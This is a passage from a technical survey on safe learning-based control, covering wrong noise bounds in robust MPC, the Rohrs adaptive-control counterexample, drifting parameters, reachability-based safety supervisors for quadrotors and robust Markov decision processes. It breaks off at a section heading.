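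Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, base their guarantees on a technique that adjusts error bands according to how reliable earlier ones were. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) cites an application of the Lipschitz approach to automotive control. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, improve the search by selecting trials for the information they provide, but keep the original safety mechanism, a Gaussian process that determines which trials are safe.

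## When the noise bound is wrong or the system drifts

LoSBO's safe trials and robust MPC's safe plans depend on bounds the designer supplies, such as the maximum size of a disturbance. A bound that is too loose only reduces performance. If a bound is too tight, the shrinking set can exclude the true model, and the agent then takes risks it would have avoided if it had learned nothing.

### How a set loses the truth

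In the one-state system used earlier, the next state is θx + u + w, the true θ is 1 and x must not exceed 2. The controller starts with a range of 0.5 to 1.5 for θ and assumes that w stays between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose that at x = 1, with no input, the disturbance is actually −0.25. The state moves to 0.75, and the controller keeps only the values of θ consistent with its assumed bound on w, which are those from 0.65 to 0.85. This range excludes the true value.

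At x = 0.75, the largest remaining θ gives a θx of 0.6375. After leaving 0.1 for the disturbance, the controller allows an input of up to 1.2625. If its target is close to the limit it may apply all of this, and the state then reaches 2.0125 with no disturbance at all. Two other controllers would have stayed within the limit:

| Controller | Set after the observation | Largest input at x = 0.75 | Next state if w = 0 |
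|---|---|---|---|
| Never learns, assumes a bound of 0.1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.775 | 1.525 |
| Learns, assumes a bound of 0.25 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| Learns, assumes a bound of 0.1 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 1.2625 | 2.0125 |

The controller that never learns uses the same incorrect noise bound as the learning controller that fails. Its larger uncertainty set for θ happens to provide enough margin to cover the error in the bound, and learning removes that margin by shrinking the set.

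The second observation allows only values of θ from 0.867 to 1.133, none of which are in the previous set. The empty intersection proves that some assumption was false, but the state has already broken the limit. Because the controller knows u, an input of zero would have produced the same contradiction while keeping the state safely at 0.75. A controller that waited one step before applying the large input would therefore have stayed within the limit this time.

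Waiting does not always help. If the second disturbance is −0.05, the two observations overlap between 0.8 and 0.85, which leaves the controller with a narrower set that is still wrong. After the full input, the state is 1.9625, just inside the limit. The controller then allows another 0.232, which takes the state to about 2.19 without a disturbance.

An empty set also doesn't show which assumption failed. In the first version of the example, a single disturbance of 0.25 caused the contradiction, but raising the disturbance bound from 0.1 to 0.108 would have removed it, and so would letting θ drift upwards by 0.017 a step.

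Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski (2017), in *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems*, suggest restarting from the original set whenever the current one becomes empty, and treating this as a sign of a sudden fault. In the example, the restarted controller would need an input of −1.12 or lower to bring the state back below 2 under every model in that set. If its motor can't push that hard, no admissible plan exists. The controller would also restart with the same false disturbance bound.

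Another fallback is used when planning fails, rather than when the set becomes empty. In *Self-Tuning Tube-based Model Predictive Control*, Tranos, Russo and Proutiere (2022) build a set around least-squares estimates that contains the true model at every step with a chosen probability. If the planning problem has no solution, their controller returns to the most recent set for which it has one. They expect this to matter little in practice, because the designer can make the failure probability very small. But that probability depends on the disturbances being independent and of known size, and on θ being constant. The fallback would not have helped at x = 0.75 either, since the wrong set made planning easier. A controller can instead compare its model's predictions with new data while still using the model, as one quadrotor does in flight.

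### The Rohrs counterexample

A family of models can leave out part of the system, an error that no disturbance bound describes. The best-known case comes from adaptive controllers of the 1970s, which kept no uncertainty set and continuously adjusted a few gains to reduce the error. By 1980 several proofs showed that such systems were stable, provided the designer knew the system's relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate the output before the input appears.

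Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that every real machine has fast dynamics that the model omits. In their example, the designer believes that the output y obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u, but the input actually passes through another stage first. That stage has the transfer function 229/(s² + 30s + 229), and its response dies away about 15 times as fast as that of the modelled part.

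The controller applies u = k_r × r + k_y × y, where r is the command and y is the measured output. It is designed to make the system follow a reference model that obeys dy/dt = −3y + 3r. If the designer's equation were complete, gains of k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 would achieve this exactly. The simulations started near these values, at 1.14 and −0.65. Each gain falls at a rate equal to the error (the measured output minus the reference model's output) times the signal the gain multiplies.

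Under the designer's equation, the system is stable for every negative k_y, so drift far below −1 would not matter. A standard stability calculation that includes the stage this equation omits gives a stability limit of about k_y = −17.

One simulation had a command of zero and a constant disturbance of 3 added to the output. The reference model's output is then zero too, so the error equals the measured output. Their product is a square, which is never negative, so k_y can only fall. As k_y falls, the stronger feedback suppresses more of the disturbance, and the drift slows but never stops. The error stayed small and steady for a long time, and then the system became unstable.

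If k_y changes slowly compared with the output, it passes −17 after about 800 seconds. This time is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, so with a disturbance of 0.3 it would be about 22 hours. An engineer who tested the controller for an afternoon would miss the instability. Rohrs and colleagues stress that a smaller disturbance still causes instability if it lasts long enough, only later.

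The same thing happened with a constant command of 2 and a disturbance that oscillated at 8 radians a second with an amplitude of 0.5. The gain k_r adjusts until the error averages almost zero. But the measured output is the reference model's output plus the error, so the average product of output and error is the average squared error. This stays positive, so k_y keeps falling, and k_r rises to keep the average output correct. Every pair of gains with k_r = 0.5 − k_y produces that output, and the gains move along this line until they reach its unstable part.

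Instability came much faster at 16.1 radians a second, where the real system's response lags by half a cycle, so a correction reinforces the error it should cancel. At this frequency, a large enough oscillation in the command alone made the system unstable within a 20-second simulation, but a slightly larger one at 8 radians a second did not. Rohrs and colleagues also found that filtering the output or the error, as others had proposed, did not solve the problem.

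Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described the slow drift as a new kind of instability, absent from feedback systems with fixed gains. They pointed out that even a tiny neglected delay in the system's response can break the condition that the earlier proofs relied on.

In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström attributed the trouble to uninformative data. A constant command can determine only one combination of the two gains, so disturbances can push them along the line of values that share that combination. A slowly oscillating command determines both gains, and Åström argued that the omitted dynamics then do no harm if the oscillation is slow enough and large enough. For cases where the designer can't choose the command, he suggested monitoring how informative it is and, when it isn't informative enough, either adding small test signals or switching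 adaptation off.

In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) wrote that existing adaptive algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods. They softened this conclusion in the 1985 version, accepting the algorithms where there is a safeguard, such as a backup controller known to be stable. They also discussed test signals, but warned that these may protect against only extremely small errors and disturbances.

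### What each remedy gives up

Engineers responded with rules that stop the drift. A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is below a threshold, and *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) adds one to a nonlinear controller. Projection keeps the gains inside a region the designer has chosen. Leakage, also called σ-modification, continually pulls the gains towards a fixed value, usually zero. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) recommends dead zones and normalisation, which scales the updates to the size of the signals, and mentions projection as another option.

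The constant disturbance of 3 shows what the first three rules do. The settings here are only illustrations, and the figures again assume that the gain changes slowly:

| Remedy | Setting | Where k_y settles | Error that remains | The remedy fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Ignore errors below 0.3 | −4.5 | 0.3 | the threshold is below about 0.09 |
| Projection | Keep k_y at −5 or above | −5 | 0.27 | the limit is beyond about −17 |
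| Leakage | Pull towards zero at a rate of 0.1 | −2.5 | 0.5 | the rate is below about 0.0004 |

A controller with a dead zone ignores any error smaller than the threshold, including errors it could have corrected. The threshold must also be large enough for the disturbance. If the disturbance were 12 instead of 3, a threshold of 0.3 would let k_y drift to −19.5, past the stability limit.

Projection sacrifices the least while the gains are well inside the region, because it doesn't change adaptation there. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that projection keeps the system's signals bounded for a certain class of omitted dynamics, and works out the limits for the Rohrs example. To calculate such limits, the designer has to know something about the omitted dynamics. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development*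 (2017) reports that projection prevented drift in experiments, but that there is no well-defined procedure for choosing the bound. Projection resembles an uncertainty set that never shrinks, and it protects the system for the same reason the controller with the fixed range for θ stayed safe.

Leakage needs no threshold, but it biases the gains even when there is no disturbance. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) points out that a controller with leakage can't be expected to estimate the unknown parameter reliably. The guaranteed error is also proportional to the size of that parameter, so the designer can't calculate it in advance. Leakage also makes the gains decay. If the disturbance in the example stopped, k_y would halve about every seven seconds. A system that needs feedback to remain stable could then become unstable until the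 error grew large enough to restore the gain, and the cycle might repeat in short bursts.

Researchers are still working on this problem. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) proposes ending adaptation based on the controller's performance.

### Bayesian beliefs in a wrong family

A Bayesian agent revises each model's probability with every observation and never discards a model outright, so it recovers more easily from a single bad observation. Suppose it assumes Gaussian disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.05 and starts with no preference among the values of θ. After the disturbance of −0.25, its 95% range is 0.65 to 0.85, the same as the MPC controller's set. After the undisturbed second observation, the range is 0.76 to 0.92. This still excludes the true value, and there is no empty set to reveal the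 error. But five more undisturbed observations at x = 1 would bring the true value back into the range.

More data do not correct an assumption that is wrong throughout. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, analysed what happens when no model in the family is right. Under fairly general conditions, the agent's beliefs concentrate on the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, the one that gives the data the highest average log-probability. The spread of these beliefs depends on how noisy the agent assumes the data to be, but the estimate's error depends on the actual noise, so a 95% range can miss even this closest model far more than 5% of the time.

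In the example, suppose the disturbances average zero but have a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of the assumed 0.05. The estimate still converges to the true θ, but the agent's ranges are only a third as wide as they should be. They contain the true value about 49% of the time, no matter how many observations the agent gathers.

A steady offset is worse. If a constant push of −0.05 acts on the state in addition to the noise the agent has allowed for, and x stays at 1, the agent's beliefs settle on θ = 0.95. After 100 observations the 95% range extends only 0.01 either side of the estimate, so it almost never contains the true value, 1. If x had stayed at 0.5, the beliefs would have settled on 0.9. Which wrong model fits best depends on where the system operated while the agent was learning, so an agent that then moves to a new region keeps a confident estimate that fits only the old one.

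Set-membership estimation handles this offset better because its coverage depends only on the disturbance bound. If every disturbance were −0.05, its set would stay at 0.85 to 1.05, which is wide but still contains the true value.

### Following a parameter that moves

The true model can also change after the set has shrunk. In the earlier MPC example, two observations narrowed the range for θ to 0.95 to 1.019, while the true value was 1. If θ now rises by 0.02 a step, it reaches 1.02 at the next step, which is outside the set.

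If the designer knows that θ moves by at most 0.02 per step, a controller like Lorenzen and colleagues' can widen the set by 0.02 on each side before intersecting it with the next observation. The set becomes 0.93 to 1.039, which contains 1.02. Widening after the intersection would not be enough, because the intersection might already have removed the new value.

A widened set does not shrink to a point. An observation k steps old gives bounds that are looser by 0.02 × k on each side. If x stays at 1, an observation ten steps old can't narrow the set any further than the latest one does, so the controller in effect learns only from the last ten steps. With uniform disturbances and a θ that happens to stay constant, the set's average width settles at about 0.125, compared with 0.004 after 100 observations without widening.

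At x = 1, the upper end of the widened set averages 0.063 above the true θ, and θ might rise by another 0.02 before the input takes effect. On average, the controller gives up 0.083 of the 0.9 it could apply if θ were known and fixed, and this loss persists however long it runs. Slower drift reduces the loss, but not in proportion. When drift is slow, the final width grows roughly with the square root of the product of the drift rate and the disturbance range, so the drift must be about a quarter as fast to halve the width.

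If θ drifts, the controller also has to keep using test signals indefinitely to collect informative data, whereas with a constant θ it could eventually switch them off. If x stays so close to zero that observations rule nothing out, the set grows back to the original range of 0.5 to 1.5 within 25 steps.

Widening also breaks robust MPC's proof that a safe plan always remains, because the proof requires each set to lie inside the previous one. Tanaskovic and colleagues solve this by including the future widening in the plan. With a set of 0.95 to 1.019 today, the controller prepares for 0.93 to 1.039 one step later and 0.91 to 1.059 the step after that. New observations can only narrow the range already allowed for each future step, so successive sets for the same step are nested again. At the end of the plan, the controller guards against the whole original set, which completes the proof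 but adds caution. Tanaskovic and colleagues note that a longer plan reduces this added caution.

Their method applies to systems that are stable without control, and it stores only a fixed number of recent measurements. They simulated three connected water tanks in which the openings of two valves changed over time. The controller had to make the level in the middle tank follow a target while keeping the level in the first tank below 12 cm and the levels in descending order from the first tank to the third. It kept every limit. A similar controller broke a limit when it used least squares with forgetting, which multiplies the weight of each old measurement by 0.9 at every step. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting, because the second controller also ignored the uncertainty in its estimate and treated the limits on water levels as soft.

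*Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty* (Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to systems described by their internal states. The matrices A and B are known, but an offset added to the state is unknown and may drift at a bounded rate. The controller widens the constraint from each old measurement according to the measurement's age, then intersects all the constraints, so the set always contains the current offset. The paper proves that a safe plan always remains. Both versions of the controller guard against every offset in the set. One enforces limits on the state for every possible disturbance, while the other lets the random noise break them with a small chosen probability.

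An offset is easier to track than θ because it acts on the state directly. The controller learns as much about the offset from an observation at x = 0 as from one at x = 1, so it doesn't need to disturb the system to keep its set small. Bujarbaruah and colleagues say a designer could also treat errors in A and B as part of the offset. The offset would then change with the state and the input, so a bound on its rate of change would have to allow for how quickly they change.

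### Why a sliding window can mislead

A simpler way to cope with drift is to use a sliding window, where the agent keeps only its last W observations and discards the rest. Short windows leave large random errors, and long ones include outdated data. Still, a well-chosen window works well in simple choices between options, like the safe-or-risky example.

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a window can fail when actions also determine where the agent goes next. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms with two buttons. One button opens the door and the other does nothing, so the robot can always cross with a single press. Halfway through the window, the buttons swap roles. If the robot mostly pressed the dead button in each half, neither button will appear to work in the pooled data.

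After 185 presses of each button, Hoeffding's interval allows a success rate of at most about 0.1, so every model in the robot's set implies that crossing takes at least ten presses on average. After 18,500 presses of each, that minimum average rises to 100, so a longer window makes the problem worse. None of these models resembles the system at any single moment. The error is serious for an optimistic agent because its regret guarantee requires that at least the most favourable model in the set allow quick movement between states.

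Cheung and colleagues widen the intervals for the transition probabilities beyond what random error requires. If the robot adds 0.1 to its intervals, it always considers a success rate of at least 0.1 possible, however long the window is. If the system has drifted by less than the added width during the window, the set also contains the current system. The analysis assumes a limit on the total change over the run, so larger drifts can happen only a limited number of times. Because the agent is optimistic, widening the intervals makes it more willing to explore, whereas in robust MPC widening makes the controller more cautious.

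When the limit on total change is known, the method's regret bound grows as T^(3/4), ignoring factors for the size of the problem. Regret is measured against the best long-run average reward that each step's system would allow. The best window length grows roughly as √T, and the added width shrinks as T^(−1/4). For a million steps, before constants, the window is 1,000 observations and the added width is about 0.03. The bound also contains the fourth root of the total change. If the system drifts at a constant rate, total change is proportional to T, so the bound is too. It then allows a fixed loss at every step, much as the MPC controller's set for a drifting θ never shrinks to a point.

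Cheung and colleagues also proposed a method for agents that do not know how much the system will change. It divides the run into blocks, tries different window lengths and added widths, and favours the settings that have earned the most reward. Its regret grows at the same rate as when the amount of change is known. This method suits an agent that can tolerate some poor blocks, but not a controller with hard limits, which may discover that its drift bound is too small only when it violates a limit.

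Estimating the drift rate from past data is still risky, because the smallest rate consistent with all observations can never exceed the true maximum rate but can easily fall below it. In the earlier MPC example, the first two observations were consistent with a constant θ, so this estimate would have been zero just before θ began to rise. Tanaskovic and colleagues argue that a known bound is a reasonable assumption, since adaptive control is practical only when a system changes more slowly than it responds to its inputs. Such a bound may be usable for gradual wear, but a valve that suddenly sticks can change the system more in a single step than the bound allows.

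## A quadrotor that stops trusting its own model

Tanaskovic and colleagues' controller restarts only when its set becomes empty, which may be too late to prevent a violation. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that warns a quadrotor earlier. The system computes where the quadrotor can fly safely and lets a learning algorithm control it there. A supervisor takes over at the edge of that region, or sooner if recent measurements cast doubt on the computation.

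The model covers only vertical motion. Its state is the quadrotor's height and vertical speed, and the vehicle must stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. The vertical acceleration is k_T × u + k_0 − 9.8 + d, where u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1, and d is the model's error. The team measured k_T and k_0 on the ground with a scale. Fisac and colleagues call d a disturbance, but they treat it as a fixed, unknown function of height and speed, so the uncertainty about it is mostly epistemic and flight data can reduce it. The uncertainty set is an interval for d at each height and speed.

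### A game between the controller and the model error

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the safe region by treating flight as a game. The controller chooses the thrust to keep the vehicle away from the floor and ceiling. An imaginary opponent sees the thrust, then chooses d within its interval to make the vehicle hit one of them. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that real disturbances don't react to the controller. But whatever thrust the controller picks, one of the possible disturbances will be the worst, and the guarantee has to cover it.

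The value of the game, V, is the smallest clearance the vehicle will ever have from the floor or ceiling if both sides play perfectly. A computer calculates V on a grid of heights and speeds, starting with the clearance at each grid point. It then repeatedly replaces V with the smaller of that clearance and the best value the controller can guarantee a moment later, until V stops changing. The safe set contains every state where V is at least zero. The safe action is the thrust that most raises V, or most slows its fall, against the worst d.

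Suppose that full thrust would accelerate the vehicle upwards at 4 m/s² if the model were exact, and that the vehicle is descending at 2 m/s. The height it needs to stop depends on the lowest value of d in the interval:

| Interval for d near the floor (m/s²) | Worst upward acceleration at full thrust (m/s²) | Height needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.57 |
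| −0.2 to 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.53 |
| d known to be 0 | 4.0 | 0.50 |

With the first interval, a vehicle one metre up has a V of 0.2, because in the worst case it stops 20 cm above the floor.

While V is positive, the learning algorithm may issue any command. When V reaches zero, the supervisor replaces that command with the safe action. Engineers call this rule least restrictive because the supervisor intervenes only when it has to. The rule works with any learning algorithm, and in flight the supervisor only has to look up V and the safe action in a table. Fisac and colleagues apply the full safe action at the edge because it gains the most clearance, which helps if the model is wrong. A milder correction would be enough if the intervals were right.

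### Tightening the bound with flight data

The vehicle measures d by subtracting the acceleration its model predicts from the acceleration it observes. A Gaussian process, the statistical model behind SafeOpt's error bands, turns these measurements into an estimate and a 95% interval for d at every grid point. The computer then solves the game again with the new intervals. Narrower intervals give the opponent a smaller range of d to choose from, so the safe set grows and the learning algorithm can fly the vehicle faster and lower.

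If the designer chooses a higher confidence level, the intervals widen and there may be no safe set. A lower level gives a larger safe set, but later data are more likely to contradict it. At any level, the confidence applies to one state at a time, as with SafeOpt's band of two standard deviations.

An interval that is too narrow can cause a crash. Suppose the vehicle in the example has learned the interval from −0.2 to 0.8, but d is actually −1 near the floor. The supervisor applies full thrust only when the vehicle is down to 0.53 metres. The vehicle needs 0.67 metres to stop, so it hits the floor at about 0.9 m/s. With the original interval, the supervisor would have applied full thrust at 0.80 metres and prevented the crash.

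### What still holds if the bound is wrong in places

The usual safety proof assumes that the interval for d is correct everywhere the vehicle is allowed to fly. Fisac and colleagues proved that a much weaker condition is enough. If the intervals are correct at every state where V equals some particular value, such as 0.3, the safe action can keep V from falling below that value, even if the intervals are wrong at every state with a lower V.

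For example, suppose an unexpected draught makes the intervals wrong only below 25 centimetres. Every state with a V of 0.3 is at least 30 centimetres from the floor, so the intervals are correct there. A supervisor that applies the safe action when V falls to 0.3 will keep the vehicle out of the draught. If the supervisor instead waits until V reaches zero, the vehicle may descend into the draught, where the computed safe action no longer guarantees a recovery.

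The theorem doesn't specify which value of V the supervisor should defend, because that depends on where the intervals are wrong, which can't be known in advance. The supervisor has to choose the value based on the data.

### Checking the bound between updates

Solving the game again takes seconds or minutes, while the vehicle keeps flying. New readings can update the Gaussian process much faster, and the supervisor uses those readings to check the intervals used to compute the current safe set.

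Ideally, the supervisor would calculate the probability that at least one value of V between zero and its current value meets the theorem's condition, and would take over whenever this probability fell to a chosen threshold. This would put a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for all time, if the Gaussian process describes d correctly. But the calculation involves the joint probability that d lies within its intervals at many states, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at once.

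In the flights, Fisac and colleagues used a simpler check that considers only the current state. It calculates the probability, given all the data so far, that d lies within the interval used to compute the safe set. Immediately after a recomputation this is 95% everywhere. Suppose the original estimate was zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², so that the interval runs from −0.39 to 0.39. As new readings shift the estimate, confidence in the interval falls:

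| New estimate of d (m/s²) | Probability that d is within the old interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| −0.1 | 92% |
| −0.2 | 83% |
| −0.3 | 68% |
| −0.4 | 48% |

With a threshold of 80%, the supervisor would take over somewhere between −0.2 and −0.3, before the estimate had left the interval. It returns control once confidence recovers, for example when the vehicle climbs to a height where the model still fits. Raising the threshold reduces the risk of acting too late but causes more interventions over small discrepancies.

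The table uses a standard deviation of 0.2 throughout, as Fisac and colleagues did in flight for simplicity. The Gaussian process's noise and smoothness settings also stay fixed between recomputations, so even very surprising readings shift the estimate without widening the uncertainty around it.

The simpler check has a weaker guarantee. With at least the calculated probability, the safe action will not reduce V at the current state, but the guarantee does not extend to the states the vehicle reaches next. Fisac and colleagues describe the check as a useful heuristic for keeping the vehicle out of regions where the model fails. The check also ignores the direction of the error, so an updraught that pushes the vehicle away from the floor can trigger an intervention as easily as a downdraught.

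### Three flight experiments

The first experiment tested the safe set with a fixed interval of −1.5 to 1.5 m/s² for d and no online check. A Pelican quadrotor had to alternate between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres. It started in mid-air with every weight in its learning algorithm at zero, so its first command was zero thrust and it fell. When it reached the edge of the safe set, the supervisor applied full thrust, and the quadrotor stopped just above the floor.

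For a while, control switched rapidly between the supervisor and the learning algorithm. This slowed learning, because the algorithm learns from the results of its own commands and the supervisor kept overriding them. After about 40 seconds the algorithm got the vehicle to climb towards its target, and by 60 seconds the vehicle was roughly following the required path. The supervisor then stepped in only during the fast descents, and the vehicle did not crash at any point.

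The second experiment used the whole system. The Pelican started with the same interval and a hand-tuned controller. After 10 seconds of flight, the computer calculated new intervals from the data and solved the game again, which took about 2 seconds. The new safe set was too large because the intervals were based on too few readings. Soon afterwards, the vehicle measured values of d close to the edge of its interval. Confidence fell, and the supervisor repeatedly made the vehicle climb instead of letting it follow its target towards the floor.

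A second recomputation, with 20 seconds of data, gave a safe set larger than the original but smaller than the faulty one. The vehicle resumed its task, and low confidence did not cause the supervisor to intervene again. The vehicle's path eventually left the original safe set but always stayed within the final one, even before that set was computed.

The second recomputation readmitted models that the first had ruled out, which robust MPC never does. When the model sets aren't nested, a recomputation can shrink the safe set and leave the vehicle outside it. The online check reduced this risk by keeping the vehicle high while the intervals were in doubt.

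In the third experiment, a lighter Hummingbird quadrotor followed a slow wave up and down, with an initial interval of −2 to 2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the team switched on a fan on the floor. The fan pointed sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the quadrotor descended. The quadrotor used some of its control effort to stay level in the airflow, which changed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include.

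The team flew the vehicle with and without the online check, and did not recompute the safe set in either case. Without the check, the vehicle hit the ground repeatedly. With it, the supervisor detected the discrepancy near the floor and kept the vehicle out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

The fan experiment shows that the check can prevent crashes that a safe set alone does not, but it tested only one kind of disturbance. The fan also suited the method because its effect built up gradually, so the supervisor could detect it while the vehicle still had room to stop. The theory assumes d changes smoothly from one state to the next. A sudden downdraught just above the floor could cause a crash before the estimate had shifted enough to trigger an intervention.

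### From two state variables to ten

An on-board controller handled sideways motion in all three experiments, so the game involved only height and vertical speed. The computation needed to solve such a game grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 50 grid points per variable, a game with two variables needs 2,500 points, while one with ten needs almost 10¹⁷. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) estimates a thousandth of a second per point. At that rate, the ten-variable game would take about three million years.

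Herbert and colleagues made a ten-variable model manageable in three steps. They first limited the quadrotor to small tilts, so that the game splits into separate games for the two horizontal directions and the vertical one. Two of these have four variables and the third has two. They then started each update from the previous solution instead of from scratch. Finally, they solved the game on a coarse grid before refining the answer on a fine one. These are the times for an update on a 2015 laptop:

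| Method | Time to update the ten-variable safe set |
|---|---|
| Separate games | 3.1 hours |
| Separate games, starting from the previous solution | 22 minutes |
| All three steps | 2 minutes |

In a simulated flight, with the computer also running other tasks, an update took 206.6 seconds on average. The vehicle was following a figure of eight when wind appeared in one corner of the room. It retreated to a smaller region, defined by a safer value of V, and stayed there until the update was ready. That wait is acceptable if the vehicle can hover in a calm part of the room, but the wind could change again in that time.

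Updates were much faster with the two-variable model. When conditions hadn't changed, an update took 0.13 seconds on average, compared with 2.60 seconds for the original method. After simulated wind appeared near the floor, it took 0.71 seconds instead of 2.43. Most of the delay then came from collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process, so solving the game faster did little to shorten the vehicle's wait.

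The simulated wind pushed the vehicle away from the floor. Once the vehicle had learned this, it could descend almost to the bottom of its path again. In the earlier fan experiment, the vehicle could not recover the lower part of its range because the team had switched off recomputation.

### Faster updates in recent flights

One way to speed up the computation is to keep improving the safe set while the robot moves. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes each improved version available as soon as it is ready, typically one to three times a second in simulation. A faster variant recalculates only the grid points near the edge of the safe set that need correcting. The paper also reports hardware tests in which ground robots and quadrotors adapted to new obstacles and wind.

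If conditions get worse, two of the algorithms first shrink the safe set, so that each step leaves fewer unsafe states wrongly labelled as safe. The robot still isn't guaranteed to be safe during the update, since it may already be in one of those states when the wind rises.

*From Space to Time*, by Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), trains a neural network before flight to solve the game for disturbances that grow at various rates. In flight, the quadrotor measures the current disturbance and how fast it is changing, then looks up the matching solution. The plan assumes the disturbance will keep growing at the worst measured rate. The designer must supply a limit on how sharply the disturbance varies from place to place, and a fallback region where the vehicle can stay safe even in the strongest possible wind.

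In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) measured how much caution a learned bound can remove in real flight. They flew a small Crazyflie quadrotor through a narrowing artificial canyon, where air reflected from the walls disturbed it. The system predicted the disturbance from recent flight data and allowed a margin of three standard deviations on either side of the prediction. It approximated the reachable states by zonotopes, which are symmetric, flat-sided shapes, so that it could check each command quickly with six state variables. If a command failed the check, a backup controller took over and the learning algorithm skipped that training step.

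Averaged over five flights, the system classified 24.99% of commands in the canyon as safe with fixed worst-case bounds and 63.1% with learned bounds, so the algorithm could learn from far more of its own commands. The safety guarantee is weaker than Fisac and colleagues' because the backup is an LQR controller designed for undisturbed flight rather than the best response to the worst disturbance. The predictions also assume that disturbances follow a regular pattern, so they don't cover an abrupt push.

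The fastest updates come from control barrier functions, which don't require the controller to solve a game in flight. A barrier function gives each state a safety margin, and the controller limits how quickly that margin can fall as it approaches zero. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (2025) describes a test in which a 38-gram quadrotor flew beside a tower fan. Its model had no prior training and learned from the last 10 seconds of flight. Safety improved during the flight, so the quadrotor was less well protected at the start.

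In *Neural Barriers* (2026), the model learns from up to 60 seconds of flight in wind of 7.6 m/s, but its error bound depends only on the model's errors over about the last second. The bound is updated ten times a second, so it can widen soon after the fan's effect changes, even if the model takes longer to adapt.

*LBA-CBF* (2026) goes further and estimates the sideways force on a Crazyflie from only its last three time steps. It compares 250,000 candidate forces with the observed motion, and the experiments used the setting that relies on the best fit. The vehicle avoided an obstacle while carrying a swinging payload, whose force never became constant. Such a short record suits a changing force, but it can make the bound too narrow when the model error is fixed, as the Pelican's first 10 seconds of data did.

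## Learning which parts of a decision problem are adversarial

Fisac and colleagues' supervisor takes over early only where recent measurements cast doubt on its model. Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013) had already applied a similar rule to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*. In their problem, some actions have random outcomes with fixed probabilities, an adversary controls the outcomes of the others, and the agent doesn't initially know which are which. The agent first assumes that every action has random outcomes. It becomes pessimistic about an action only when the results fall too far below its predictions.

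### The robust Markov decision process

At each step of a Markov decision process, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and collects a reward r(s, a). It then moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A robust Markov decision process gives each state-action pair an uncertainty set U(s, a) of probability distributions for the next state. The agent plans as if an adversary chose the distribution from that set.

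If the problem lasts a fixed number of steps, the agent can find the policy with the best worst case by working backwards from the end. The robust Bellman equation gives the value of being in state s at step t:

V_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V_{t+1}(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In the ordinary Bellman equation, each U(s, a) contains a single distribution.

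The equation assumes that the adversary can choose separately for every state and action. This property, called rectangularity, makes planning fast but can make the agent too cautious. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a route that crosses two bridges. Each bridge is open with probability 0.9 in good weather and 0.5 in a storm, and a storm never hits both. The route is then passable with probability at least 0.45. Under rectangularity, the storm can hit both bridges, which lowers that probability to 0.25, so the agent would choose a certain reward of 0.4 over a route worth at least 0.45.

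### Why optimism alone fails

Earlier work on robust decision processes took the uncertainty sets as given and treated every part of the problem as adversarial. Lim and colleagues show how an adversary can exploit an agent that instead treats every part as random and learns with a standard optimistic algorithm such as UCRL2.

In their example, the agent chooses among three routes. Route 1 reliably earns 0.18 a step. Route 2 goes to junction A, which leads either to a good region earning 0.25 a step or to junction B. Route 3 goes straight to junction B, which leads either to another good region or to a bad one earning 0.01 a step. The adversary controls both junctions.

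At first the adversary always sends the agent to a good region, and the agent spends equal time on routes 2 and 3. The adversary then sends every trip on route 2 through junction B to the bad region. After this second period has lasted as long as the first, half of the agent's visits to junction B have led to the good region, so it values that junction at 0.13. Half of its visits to junction A led to the good region and half to junction B, so it values route 2 at 0.19. It still prefers route 2 to the sure 0.18, although route 2 now earns 0.01 a step and the average over the whole run has dropped to 0.17. The agent's estimate for route 2 is too high because it assumes that the junctions behave independently, while the adversary makes them fail together.

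### Random until the results fall short

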